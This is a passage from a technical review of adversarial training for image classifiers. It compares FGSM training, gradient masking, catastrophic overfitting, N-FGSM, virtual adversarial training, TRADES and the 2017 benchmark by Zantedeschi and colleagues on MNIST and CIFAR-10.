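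The effect disappeared when they built the examples without the true label. Their preferred method picks the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability and changes each pixel's value by ε to make that class more probable. A model trained and tested with this method had an accuracy of 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% under attack with ε = 8. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their changes are more varied.

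*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes this explanation. It reports label leaking in networks whose training examples were generated without true labels. It also suggests that after single-step training, a small step along the gradient can lower the loss, which would mean the network has made the attack perturb inputs in the wrong direction.

Label leaking hardly affects the MNIST result above. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined that classifier and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, at ε = 0.3. This is less than one percentage point, whereas adversarial training reduced the error by more than 70 points.

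### Gradient masking

Single-step training left models vulnerable to iterative attacks even when the training attack did not use the true label. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception model on least-likely-class examples, and it had 73.9% accuracy under the same single-step attack with ε = 16. Under an iterative version of the attack, its accuracy was 1.5%, barely more than the 0.7% of an ordinary model.

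Tramèr and colleagues explain the gap by noting that single-step training has two very different solutions. The model may have no adversarial examples within ε of the data, or its loss surface may curve near the data so that a single gradient no longer leads to the adversarial examples that exist. The training loss is low in both cases because the parameters control the attack as well as the classifier.

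A small change to the two-class model produces the second solution. Each pixel's contribution to the logit gets a kink, centred on the pixel's value in the training image and about a thousandth of the pixel range wide, that reverses the slope there from 0.1 to −0.1 or vice versa. Together the 784 kinks can shift the logit by less than 0.1, but they make FGSM move every pixel the wrong way, which raises the logit from 3 to about 10.8. The FGSM example is now easier to classify than the clean image, as also happens in label leaking. Moving every pixel the opposite way still lowers the logit to about −4.8.

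An attacker can first take a random step to move each pixel out of its kink, where the gradient is wrong. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can use 0.05 for the random step and 0.05 for a gradient step. The random step typically shifts the logit by only 0.14, but the gradient at the new point is correct. The gradient step then lowers the logit by 3.9, to around −0.9, so the attack succeeds with a gradient step of half the full size.

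Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern in the model from Kurakin and colleagues. The table gives error rates on ImageNet. The attacks all use ε = 16/256 and push the image toward the least likely class.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | After single-step training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Single step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then single step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
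| Single step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

Against an ordinary model, a single-step attack is much stronger when computed from the model's own parameters than when transferred from another model. Single-step training reverses this, making the transferred attack stronger. Two gradient steps also work less well against the trained model than a random step followed by one gradient step, so the gradient at the original image is a less useful first step than a random direction.

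Further measurements rule out a flatter loss as the explanation. The average gradient length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, and the single-step attack reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack could find, down from 19% on the ordinary model. Zantedeschi and colleagues use this result to argue for noise as a defense, because they think smoothing the loss in a few adversarial directions sharpens it in others.

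Tramèr and colleagues proposed taking some of the training examples from other, fixed models, whose gradients the model being trained cannot distort. For Inception v3, this cut the highest error across a range of transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%, but the model still failed against white-box iterative attacks. They also trained a network on MNIST with their random-step examples. It classified more than 90% of such examples correctly but only 18.0% of PGD examples.

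### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, followed FGSM training epoch by epoch and found that the failure, which they named catastrophic overfitting, is sudden. The network at first gains some robustness to PGD. Then, within a couple of epochs, its accuracy under PGD falls to 0%, even on the training images, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high.

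They also found that a different random start could prevent it. Their version draws each pixel's initial change uniformly from the whole permitted range, (−ε, ε), takes a gradient step of size s, and clips the total change to that range. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, under a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Starting point | Step size s | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
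|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The image itself, training stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Random, training stopped early | 16/255 | 70.93% | 40.38% |

Clean accuracy does not reveal the failure, since the network with the highest clean accuracy in the table has no robustness. Wong and colleagues recommend running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch, and stopping training when accuracy on the attacked images suddenly drops.

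Tramèr and colleagues had already used a random start, but it was not enough because the details of the start matter. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues ran each version ten times. Training with the older random start gave an average accuracy under PGD of 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others failed completely. Training with a uniform start and a full-sized step gave an average of 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

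At least on MNIST, this robustness is not another case of masked gradients. Wong and colleagues used exact verification to prove that, for a small network, 96.8% of test images had no adversarial example within ε = 0.1. The figure for a network trained on PGD examples was 96.7%.

A random start often only postpones the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from the 20th epoch to the 70th. Random-start training also has trouble with larger perturbations. At ε = 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured 22.24% accuracy under PGD for random-start training and 30.65% for training on ten-step PGD examples.

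Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggest that it adds variety to the training examples. Plain FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly ε, so a network can learn to resist only changes of that size. When they attacked collapsed networks with PGD, the successful changes tended to lie between 0 and ε. Training with a step of 2ε also fails, which fits this account because, after clipping, every pixel has again changed by exactly ε.

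Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps because it makes the change shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With a step of ε, the average squared change per pixel is two thirds of ε², so the typical L2 length is 82% of FGSM's. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, instead credit the network's ability to recover from collapse. They trained without a random start but switched to PGD examples for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. It recovered each time and ended up robust.

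### Adding noise to the gradient step

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, treat the random start as noise augmentation, not as part of the attack. The noise therefore does not have to fit within ε, and there is no reason to clip the result around the clean image. Their method, N-FGSM, has three steps:

1. Add uniform noise from (−k, k) to every pixel, with k = 2ε by default.
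2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the noisy image.
3. Move every pixel of the noisy image by ε in the uphill direction, and train on the result with the original label.

The table compares N-FGSM with plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. The network is PreActResNet-18, and the attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

| ε | FGSM: clean | FGSM: under attack | N-FGSM: clean | N-FGSM: under attack |
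|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.6% | 66.0% | 88.4% | 66.1% |
| 6/255 | 85.2% | 54.0% | 84.6% | 53.9% |
| 8/255 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 44.4% |
| 12/255 | 78.5% | 0.0% | 71.0% | 30.5% |
| 16/255 | 75.9% | 0.0% | 62.9% | 19.0% |

Up to 6/255 the noise makes no difference. From 8/255 on, it separates a robust network from one with no robustness at all.

These results count against the idea that a random start works by shortening the perturbation. If the noise is independent of the gradient's signs, an N-FGSM perturbation is typically 1.5 times as long as an FGSM perturbation, yet training does not collapse. Varied noise is not enough by itself, because the noise also has to grow with the step. With the noise fixed at k = ε, increasing the unclipped step from 1.25ε to 1.5ε reduced accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 from 49.7% to 0%.

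De Jorge and colleagues think that strong noise keeps the loss surface smooth enough for a single gradient to be informative, and they cite Bishop's work on noise and regularization as support. Sharp curvature near the data makes that gradient unreliable, and training with noise penalizes such curvature. In De Jorge and colleagues' plots, the loss surface is distorted after FGSM training and smooth after N-FGSM training. The average gradient length also grows by several orders of magnitude when FGSM training collapses but stays low with N-FGSM.

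GradAlign, a method from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, smooths the loss surface directly by adding a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear around each image. Under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, it reached 44.1% accuracy, almost the same as N-FGSM, but took about three times as much computation to train. The similar results from two such different methods suggest that local linearity is what makes both work.

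De Jorge and colleagues also trained networks on noise alone, with no gradient step, and found no significant robustness to larger attacks. For ε = 8/255, N-FGSM's default noise has a standard deviation of 0.036 per pixel, somewhat less than the 0.05 that Zantedeschi and colleagues used on the same data set. Noise reduced clean accuracy much less than a gradient step of similar size, which is why N-FGSM can use so much of it.

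### When a single step is reliable

The range of ε over which plain FGSM training avoids collapse depends on the data and the network. On CIFAR-10, De Jorge and colleagues saw no collapse up to 6/255 with PreActResNet-18 or up to 8/255 with VGG-16. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training gave 25.9% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 and 0.08% at 6/255. These limits come from short training schedules, and collapse is more likely with longer ones in random-start training.

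N-FGSM extends the range, but its default settings do not always work. De Jorge and colleagues had to raise the noise to 4ε for a wider network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, and to adjust either the noise or the step size for the largest values of ε on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On a long training schedule, N-FGSM did not collapse, but its accuracy under PGD fell from a peak of 48.5% to 36.6% by the end. This slower kind of overfitting also affects PGD training, and stopping early avoids most of the drop. Training on ten-step PGD examples still gave more robust networks, and the gap grew with ε.

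*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) looks for earlier warning signs in training examples whose loss falls after the attack step, as in the kinked two-class model. A few of these examples appear before the collapse, while the network still seems robust. In the paper's experiments, a penalty that discourages them prevented the collapse and added negligible computation.

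FGSM training may not need noise to avoid collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the norm that limits the training perturbation instead of always using L∞. It reports no collapse at ε = 8/255 in any tested configuration, with only 2% training overhead over plain FGSM. However, its best result, 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, used both a noisy start and an added consistency term.

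Catastrophic overfitting was still an active problem in 2026. *SORA* (2026) surveys remedies based on random noise, added penalties and step sizes that adapt during training, and proposes another method. None of this work guarantees that a single-step method will stay reliable on a new data set or network, so a periodic check with PGD remains the practical safeguard.

In their 2017 comparison, Zantedeschi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 FGSM examples with ε = 0.05, or 12.75/255. In the experiments of de Jorge and colleagues, networks trained with plain FGSM had already lost all their robustness at 8/255. The 2017 network was different and may not have collapsed, but a good score against FGSM could not confirm that, since a collapsed network resists FGSM too.

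## Virtual adversarial training

VAT looks for the small change that most alters the model's own prediction, so it needs no label. It measures the alteration with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two lists of class probabilities, p and q:

KL(p‖q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

The divergence is zero when the lists are identical. If p is 95% for class A and 5% for class B, the divergence is 0.49 when q is 50% for each class, and 2.65 when q is 5% for A and 95% for B.

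Let p(x) be the model's prediction at an image x. VAT's penalty at x is

max KL(p(x)‖p(x + r)), taken over all changes r with an L2 length of at most ε

The training objective is the usual cross-entropy loss plus α times this penalty averaged over the images. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) kept α at 1 in all their main benchmarks and tuned only ε.

Replacing p(x) with a list that gives the correct class a probability of 1 turns the divergence into −log q for that class, which is the ordinary loss on the changed image. Adversarial training with labels therefore has the same form as VAT. VAT is called "virtual" because it uses the model's prediction as the label. When the model misclassifies x, the penalty pushes the predictions for surrounding points toward the same wrong answer, and only the ordinary loss on labelled images counteracts this.

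### Finding the direction without a gradient

VAT cannot take the gradient at the clean image, as FGSM does, because the two predictions are identical at r = 0. The divergence between them is then at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. In the two-class model, the gradient of the ordinary loss is (p − 1)·w, where w is the list of weights and p is the probability of the correct class. The gradient of the divergence is (q − p)·w, where q is that probability after the change, so it is zero when there is no change and q equals p.

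VAT uses the curvature of the divergence instead. For a small change,

KL(p(x)‖p(x + r)) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H is the Hessian of the divergence with respect to r, taken at r = 0. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which H stretches it. Among changes of length ε, the one along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, alters the prediction most.

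For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million, and the work of finding its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of pixels. Miyato and colleagues avoid computing H with this procedure:

1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move the image by ξd, where ξ is tiny, and compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to r at that point.
3. Divide this gradient by its length and use the result as the new d.
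4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run K times. Usually K = 1.
5. Set r = εd and update the parameters to reduce the ordinary loss plus α · KL(p(x)‖p(x + r)), treating both r and p(x) as fixed.

Step 2 is a finite difference. Since the gradient is zero at r = 0, the gradient at ξd is approximately ξHd, so one pass of backpropagation multiplies d by H. Repeating the multiplication is called power iteration. Each round stretches the part of d along every eigenvector by that eigenvalue, and the part with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. The 2017 paper uses ξ = 10⁻⁶. (Its printed algorithm leaves out the multiplication by ε in step 5, although the formula in the text includes it.)

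Miyato and colleagues first tried to account for how r depends on the parameters, but that part of the gradient was too volatile for the regularization to work. Treating p(x) as fixed, as well as r, improved the results further, likely because the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by moving its prediction on the clean input toward its prediction on the perturbed one.

Whether it is best to hold the clean output fixed may depend on the task. In *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, Terjék (2019) adapted VAT's search to the training of image generators and got better results without holding the clean output fixed. He also showed that VAT is a special case of Lipschitz regularization, which limits how much a network's output can change per unit of change in its input.

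### The largest eigenvalue and the average

Random perturbation training (RPT) is VAT without the search. It skips steps 2 to 4 and uses the random direction d directly. Averaged over all directions, ½ rᵀHr equals ½ε² · trace(H)/n for an image with n pixel values. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so for small ε the two penalties are:

- VAT: ½ε² × the largest eigenvalue of H
- RPT: ½ε² × the average eigenvalue of H

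RPT therefore spreads its penalty over all directions, much as noise training does.

In the two-class model, H is p(1 − p) times the matrix wwᵀ, so its only nonzero eigenvalue equals its trace. For the image with a logit of 3, this is 0.35, as in noise training. With ε = 0.1, the VAT penalty is ½ × 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.0018. A random change of the same length gives an average of 1/784 of that penalty, about 0.000002.

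The gap is also large in a deep network. Near r = 0, the divergence depends only on how the logits shift relative to one another, so with ten classes H has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, and its trace is at most nine times the largest one. For the same small ε, VAT's penalty is therefore at least 784/9 ≈ 87 times RPT's on MNIST and at least 341 times on CIFAR-10.

Longer random changes could make up the difference in principle. On MNIST, they would need to be 9 to 28 times as long as VAT's, or 19 to 56 in length for VAT's best setting, ε = 2. Even at a length of 19, the typical change per pixel is 0.67 of the full range from black to white, and the small-ε approximation no longer applies.

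The small number of nonzero eigenvalues also helps explain why one power iteration is enough. In the two-class model, one multiplication by H gives a vector parallel to w from almost any starting direction. With ten classes, it removes every component outside a space of at most nine dimensions. When Miyato and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the test error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. They infer that the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the second in their networks, and warn that one iteration might not be enough for other data sets or models.

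### Larger changes

For small ε, the strength of the penalty depends only on the product αε², so tuning either α or ε has the same effect. The approximation breaks down at the values of ε that people use in practice. This table gives the penalty for the two-class model when the change runs along the weights:

| ε | Small-ε formula | Exact, toward the boundary | Exact, away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
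| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0019 | 0.0016 |
| 2.1 | 0.78 | 2.61 | 0.23 |

The Hessian gives the same curvature for a direction and its opposite, so which of the two VAT uses depends on the random start. In this model, half the draws move the image away from the boundary, where the penalty is much lower at ε = 2.1. Training eventually covers both directions because each pass over the data makes a new draw, but VAT is a less reliable way to find adversarial examples than its definition suggests.

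A large ε also matters for defense. At ε = 0.1, doubling the weights and bias of the two-class model cuts the VAT penalty from 0.0018 to 0.0004, so VAT has the same weakness as noise training. At ε = 2.1, which Zantedeschi and colleagues used, the same doubling raises the average of the two exact penalties from 1.42 to 2.88, because the perturbation can push an input across the boundary, as in FGSM training.

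VAT may also be vulnerable to gradient masking, since its search measures slopes only at the image. The kinks that mislead FGSM in the two-class model do not mislead VAT, because they reverse every slope and VAT treats opposite directions alike. But if the kinks reverse the slopes of only half the pixels, VAT picks a direction in which the pixels' real effects cancel, so the penalty is close to zero even though the boundary has not moved.

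Suzuki and Sato (2020), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe another difficulty with choosing ε. If ε is too small, two images of the same class more than 2ε apart may still get different labels. If ε is too large, the perturbation can move an image into another class, and the penalty favours the same prediction on both sides of a true boundary. They also note that the perturbation computed for small ε always has length exactly ε, so VAT trains on the surface of the neighbourhood and not its interior. Their remedy is to raise ε gradually from zero during training.

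### Virtual adversarial directions against random ones

Miyato and colleagues compared VAT with RPT and with adversarial training that uses labels. On MNIST they averaged ten runs of a network with four hidden layers. On CIFAR-10 they averaged three runs of a convolutional network with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The table gives test errors on clean images.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
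|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.11% | 6.67% |
| RPT | 0.84% | 6.30% |
| Adversarial, L∞ limit | 0.79% | not reported |
| Adversarial, L2 limit | 0.71% | not reported |
| VAT | 0.64% | 5.81% |

Random directions alone gave more than half of VAT's improvement on MNIST and about 43% of it on CIFAR-10. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so VAT's lead over adversarial training with an L2 limit is seven images. Switching from random to worst-case directions had a larger effect than replacing the true label with the model's prediction.

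On MNIST, Miyato and colleagues searched perturbation lengths from 1 to 50 for RPT and from 0.05 to 5 for VAT, and picked the best for each on separate validation images. The comparison was therefore not biased against RPT by perturbations that were too short.

VAT has a larger advantage when labels are scarce, because its penalty also applies to unlabelled images. These are test errors when only some of the training images have labels:

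| Data set | Labelled images | RPT | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |

Miyato and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in two dimensions. Early in training, the class boundary cuts through clusters of points, and the penalty is high there. Reducing the penalty moves the boundary into the gaps between clusters, so the model gives unlabelled points the same labels as their labelled neighbours.

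VAT may outperform RPT because random directions make training less stable. RPT's penalty gives a different gradient for each random draw, and on MNIST this variation, relative to the average gradient, was up to three times as large as VAT's. To remove the difference, Miyato and colleagues averaged RPT's gradient over nine random changes per update, which cuts the variation caused by the draws to a third. They also gave RPT its best penalty weight, α = 7, left VAT's at 1, and used ε = 2 for both. RPT still had the higher error, so instability cannot fully account for the gap. The remaining explanation is the penalty itself, which for VAT concentrates on the direction where the model is most sensitive.

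These experiments measure generalization, meaning accuracy on new, unattacked images. In keeping with that aim, Miyato and colleagues searched only L∞ limits between 0.05 and 0.1 for adversarial training on MNIST, well below the 0.25 at which Goodfellow and colleagues tested their defense. Training on a direction that helps a network generalize may also help it resist attack, but error on clean test images cannot establish that.

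### The robustness test

In their one test of robustness, Miyato and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one with VAT and one without. They generated virtual adversarial examples from each network, then tested both networks on both sets at a range of perturbation sizes.

Around ε = 1, where the images were visibly damaged but still recognizable, the VAT-trained network made far fewer errors on both sets. It also resisted the examples generated from the other network. At larger values of ε, it changed its answer more often than the ordinary network did, which the paper considers natural because the image no longer shows the original object.

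The test is weak evidence for VAT as a defense. It used only virtual adversarial examples, the kind of change the VAT-trained network had learned to resist, and did not include FGSM, PGD or any attack with access to the true label. An attack whose direction partly depends on a random sign can also miss nearby errors, as in the two-class model. The results appear only as graphs, so there is no exact robust accuracy to compare with other methods.

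The perturbation sizes are hard to compare too. For their CIFAR-10 benchmarks, Miyato and colleagues first whitened the images with a linear transformation that removes correlations between pixels. An L2 length of 1 after whitening need not correspond to a length of 1 in the original pixels, so anyone who reuses an ε from such an experiment has to check whether it was measured before or after whitening.

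### TRADES and the search with many steps

Later work on robustness kept VAT's penalty but used a stronger search. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, which divides a model's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean images that the model misclassifies. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that an allowed change can move across the decision boundary. An attack on a correctly classified image can succeed only by changing the prediction, so penalizing changed predictions targets the boundary error without needing labels.

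The TRADES loss is

J(x, y) + β · max L(p(x), p(x′)), taken over all x′ within ε of x

where L is the cross-entropy between the two predictions and β is a weight, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ. This cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus a term that does not depend on x′, so the same x′ maximizes both. The gradient at x′ = x is again zero, and TRADES escapes it by starting from a slightly noisy copy of the image. The two methods differ mainly in how they proceed from there:

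| | VAT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the main experiments | L2 | L∞ |
| Search | Usually one gradient, then a single jump of length ε | 10 signed gradient steps on CIFAR-10, 40 on MNIST |
| Weight of the penalty | 1 | 1 or 6 |
| Clean prediction during the update | Fixed | Also changes with the parameters |

Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with a large residual network, under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). They included stability training, a close relative of RPT that penalizes the difference between the predictions for an image and for a copy with Gaussian noise.

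| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Stability training with Gaussian noise | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| PGD training of Mądry and colleagues | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

Penalizing changes in a model's predictions gave almost no robustness when the input perturbations were random, but a great deal when a multi-step search chose them. Zhang and colleagues cite VAT as related work but do not include it in the comparison, so the experiment does not show where VAT would fall between these two results.

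The difference between clean and robust accuracy is the boundary error that the attack exposes. It was 40 percentage points for PGD training and 28 for TRADES with a weight of 6, but the clean accuracy of TRADES was 2.4 points lower. The weight controls this tradeoff. In a separate test with ResNet-18, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, the same change in weight lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

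TRADES remains a reference point for newer defenses. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) describes it as the first adversarial training method to balance clean accuracy against robustness and treats adversarial training as still the most effective defense.

### Robustness from unlabelled images

VAT also led to the use of unlabelled images to train robust networks. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) used VAT's loss, with the clean prediction held fixed, but replaced its one-step search with PGD under an L∞ limit. They reasoned that most errors that robust networks make under attack occur because predictions change near the image, and that this change can be measured with unlabelled images.

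They also tested a version of VAT adapted to robust training. The networks had 4,000 labelled images on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN, plus up to 32,000 and 60,000 unlabelled ones respectively. With all the unlabelled images, the PGD version beat VAT under a 20-step attack by 6.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on SVHN. It beat the best methods that used only labelled images by 12.9 and 16.9 points, so VAT beat those methods by about 6.5 and 15 points.

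This result supports VAT more strongly and more directly than the clean-image benchmarks could. Most of the gain on SVHN did not depend on the stronger search. But VAT used tens of thousands of images that the purely supervised methods could not, so the result does not show that its penalty is better than theirs on the same data. The attack on SVHN was also small, with ε = 0.01, compared with 8/255 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10.

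A second strategy gives the unlabelled images fixed labels in advance. An ordinary classifier, trained on the labelled images, predicts a class for each unlabelled one, and adversarial training then uses these predictions as labels. Uesato and colleagues found that this worked better than the VAT-style loss on CIFAR-10 when unlabelled images were plentiful, and about equally well on SVHN. Combining the two worked best. Their approach reached 54.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 32.5% using the 4,000 labelled images alone and 55.5% when all the images had their true labels.

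In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 unlabelled images to the CIFAR-10 training set, gave them predicted labels and trained with the TRADES penalty. Accuracy under the strongest attack they tried at ε = 8/255 was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. They report that VAT performed worse than their method.

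The extra images alone did not provide the protection. When Carmon and colleagues used the same images and predicted labels in ordinary training, clean accuracy was 96.4% and robust accuracy was zero. On SVHN, replacing the predicted labels of 531,000 extra images with their true labels improved robust accuracy by at most one percentage point.

The target for an unlabelled image can also be a full list of probabilities. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a version of TRADES in which a separately trained ordinary network supplies this list. PGD searches for the change to the image that takes the robust network's prediction furthest from the list. The target stays the same throughout training, unlike VAT's, which changes whenever the model is updated.

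Few studies have directly tested VAT's original one-step search as a defense, but its KL divergence is still used with longer searches. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes defenses for malware detectors that must also cope with changes in malware over time. One variant uses PGD to search for the perturbation that maximizes the KL divergence between the detector's predictions on the perturbed and clean inputs. It reverses the order of the two predictions used in VAT and limits the perturbation's L∞ norm.

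## The 2017 comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The tests of FGSM training and VAT described so far had different aims and used different networks and attacks, so their results cannot be used to rank the methods. Zantedeschi and colleagues at IBM Research Ireland trained the same network with each of several defenses and attacked every version in the same way. They presented the work in November 2017 at the AISec workshop on AI and security. Their benchmark covers Gaussian noise, FGSM training and VAT, but not uniform noise, which appears only in their plots of toy data.

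### Networks, settings and attacks

The network tested on MNIST was small, with three convolutional layers of 64, 128 and 128 filters and a softmax layer. Zantedeschi and colleagues also built a ResNet, a network with a shortcut that carries one layer's output past several later ones. The ResNet resisted FGSM no better than the plain network, so they ran the remaining tests on the plain network and used the undefended ResNet to make the black-box attacks.

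The training changes had these sizes (lengths before clipping):

| Training | Setting on MNIST | L2 length | Setting on CIFAR-10 | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.3 | 8.4 | ε = 0.05 | 2.8 |
| VAT | ε = 2.1 | 2.1 | ε = 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Gaussian noise, ten copies per image | σ = 0.3 | 8.4 | σ = 0.05 | 2.8 |

On MNIST, VAT's perturbations were a quarter as long as those of the other two methods. Its ε of 2.1 comes from the VAT literature, where Miyato and colleagues tuned ε for low error on clean images rather than resistance to attack. Gaussian noise training also used ten artificial points per image, while FGSM training apparently used only one.

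The benchmark includes two other defenses that do not add training points. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels in the input, which leaves only black and white on MNIST.

All the white-box scores come from FGSM, either alone or after a random step that adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 and deducts it from the FGSM budget. DeepFool, the saliency-map attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack are scored only as black-box attacks, using examples generated on the ResNet.

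The paper gives a single result for each setting, without repeated runs or error bars, whereas Miyato and colleagues repeated their experiments with different random seeds and reported the standard deviations. An accuracy of 74% measured on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, even without variation between training runs.

### The bounded ReLU

Zantedeschi and colleagues proposed Gaussian noise together with a change to the network itself. A bounded ReLU works like an ordinary ReLU unit, except that its output stops at a ceiling t:

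f(x) = 0 if x < 0; x if 0 ≤ x < t; t if x ≥ t

They set t to 1, reasoning that a small change to the input can grow from layer to layer and that a ceiling limits this growth.

They support this with two bounds on how far the network's output F can move when the input changes by Δx. With ordinary ReLU units, the bound is M‖Δx‖, where M is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. With bounded units, it is t‖1‖, where 1 is a vector of ones, and does not depend on the weights. For ten classes and t = 1, the second bound equals √10, about 3.2, but two lists of probabilities can never be more than √2, about 1.4, apart in L2 distance, so an ordinary network satisfies it too. This bound also does not shrink with the size of the attack, so it does not guarantee that a small change has a small effect.

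The measured benefit depends on the network. Under white-box FGSM with ε = 0.1 on MNIST, accuracy without any noise training was:

| Network | Ordinary ReLU | Bounded ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional | 73.88% | 87.74% |
| ResNet | 61.88% | 58.51% |

Some of the 14-point gain on the plain network may come from gradient masking. A unit at its ceiling has a slope of zero, so it passes no gradient back, and FGSM has less information for computing its perturbation.

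Adding the bounded ReLU to Gaussian noise made little difference and sometimes weakened the defense. In the white-box test below, it lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy from 73.96% to 69.56%, but slightly increased the size of the change needed to fool the network. The paper reports results for Gaussian noise with and without the bounded ReLU. The Gaussian noise figures in the following tables are for ordinary ReLU units, so they show the effect of noise alone.

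### White-box results on MNIST

In their main white-box test, Zantedeschi and colleagues increased the FGSM step in small increments and stopped when the prediction changed. They recorded the accuracy on the resulting images, the relative perturbation (the length of the change divided by the L2 length of the image) and the average L2 distance from each attacked image to the nearest training image.

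| Training | Accuracy | Relative perturbation | Distance to training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 52.07% | 0.202 | 3.90 |
| FGSM | 56.44% | 0.226 | 4.33 |
| VAT | 73.32% | 0.308 | 6.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.96% | 0.440 | 10.36 |

Gaussian noise and VAT have practically the same accuracy. The gap of 0.64 points is 64 images in 10,000, about what random variation in the choice of test images would produce, and Zantedeschi and colleagues call the two methods on a par. The evidence in favor of noise is in the other columns. An MNIST digit typically has an L2 length of about 9, so the relative perturbations correspond to changes of roughly 1.8 for the undefended network, 2.8 for VAT and 4 for Gaussian noise.

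The accuracy column is hard to interpret. The attack stops once the prediction has changed, so a correct answer most likely means that FGSM never changed it. On that reading, FGSM failed on about half the test images against a network with no defense. That is a weakness of the attack, because a better search can find an adversarial example close to nearly every image.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. When Zantedeschi and colleagues plotted accuracy at fixed values of ε, feature squeezing was consistently among the three best defenses, along with VAT and Gaussian noise. VAT fell behind the other two for ε below 0.3, the range that Zantedeschi and colleagues consider most relevant because larger changes are easy to see. In the test with growing steps, however, feature squeezing had an accuracy of 35.61% and a relative perturbation of 0.143, both worse than for the undefended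 network.

### Why FGSM training did so badly

FGSM training raised accuracy by only four points against the same attack used in training. In Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiment, it had removed most of the errors under white-box FGSM. Zantedeschi and colleagues noticed a similar conflict with Tramèr and colleagues' results and attributed it to definitions, saying that Tramèr and colleagues used "white-box" for examples made on the original, undefended model. But Tramèr and colleagues' white-box attacks used the trained model's own parameters, so this explanation is wrong.

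The training procedure offers a better explanation. In the slides for *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks*, a talk given two weeks after the workshop, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) summarize adversarial training as "train + attack + retrain". They also write in the paper that the model has to be trained twice. This suggests that they trained an ordinary network, made FGSM examples on it once, and then trained again with those examples added.

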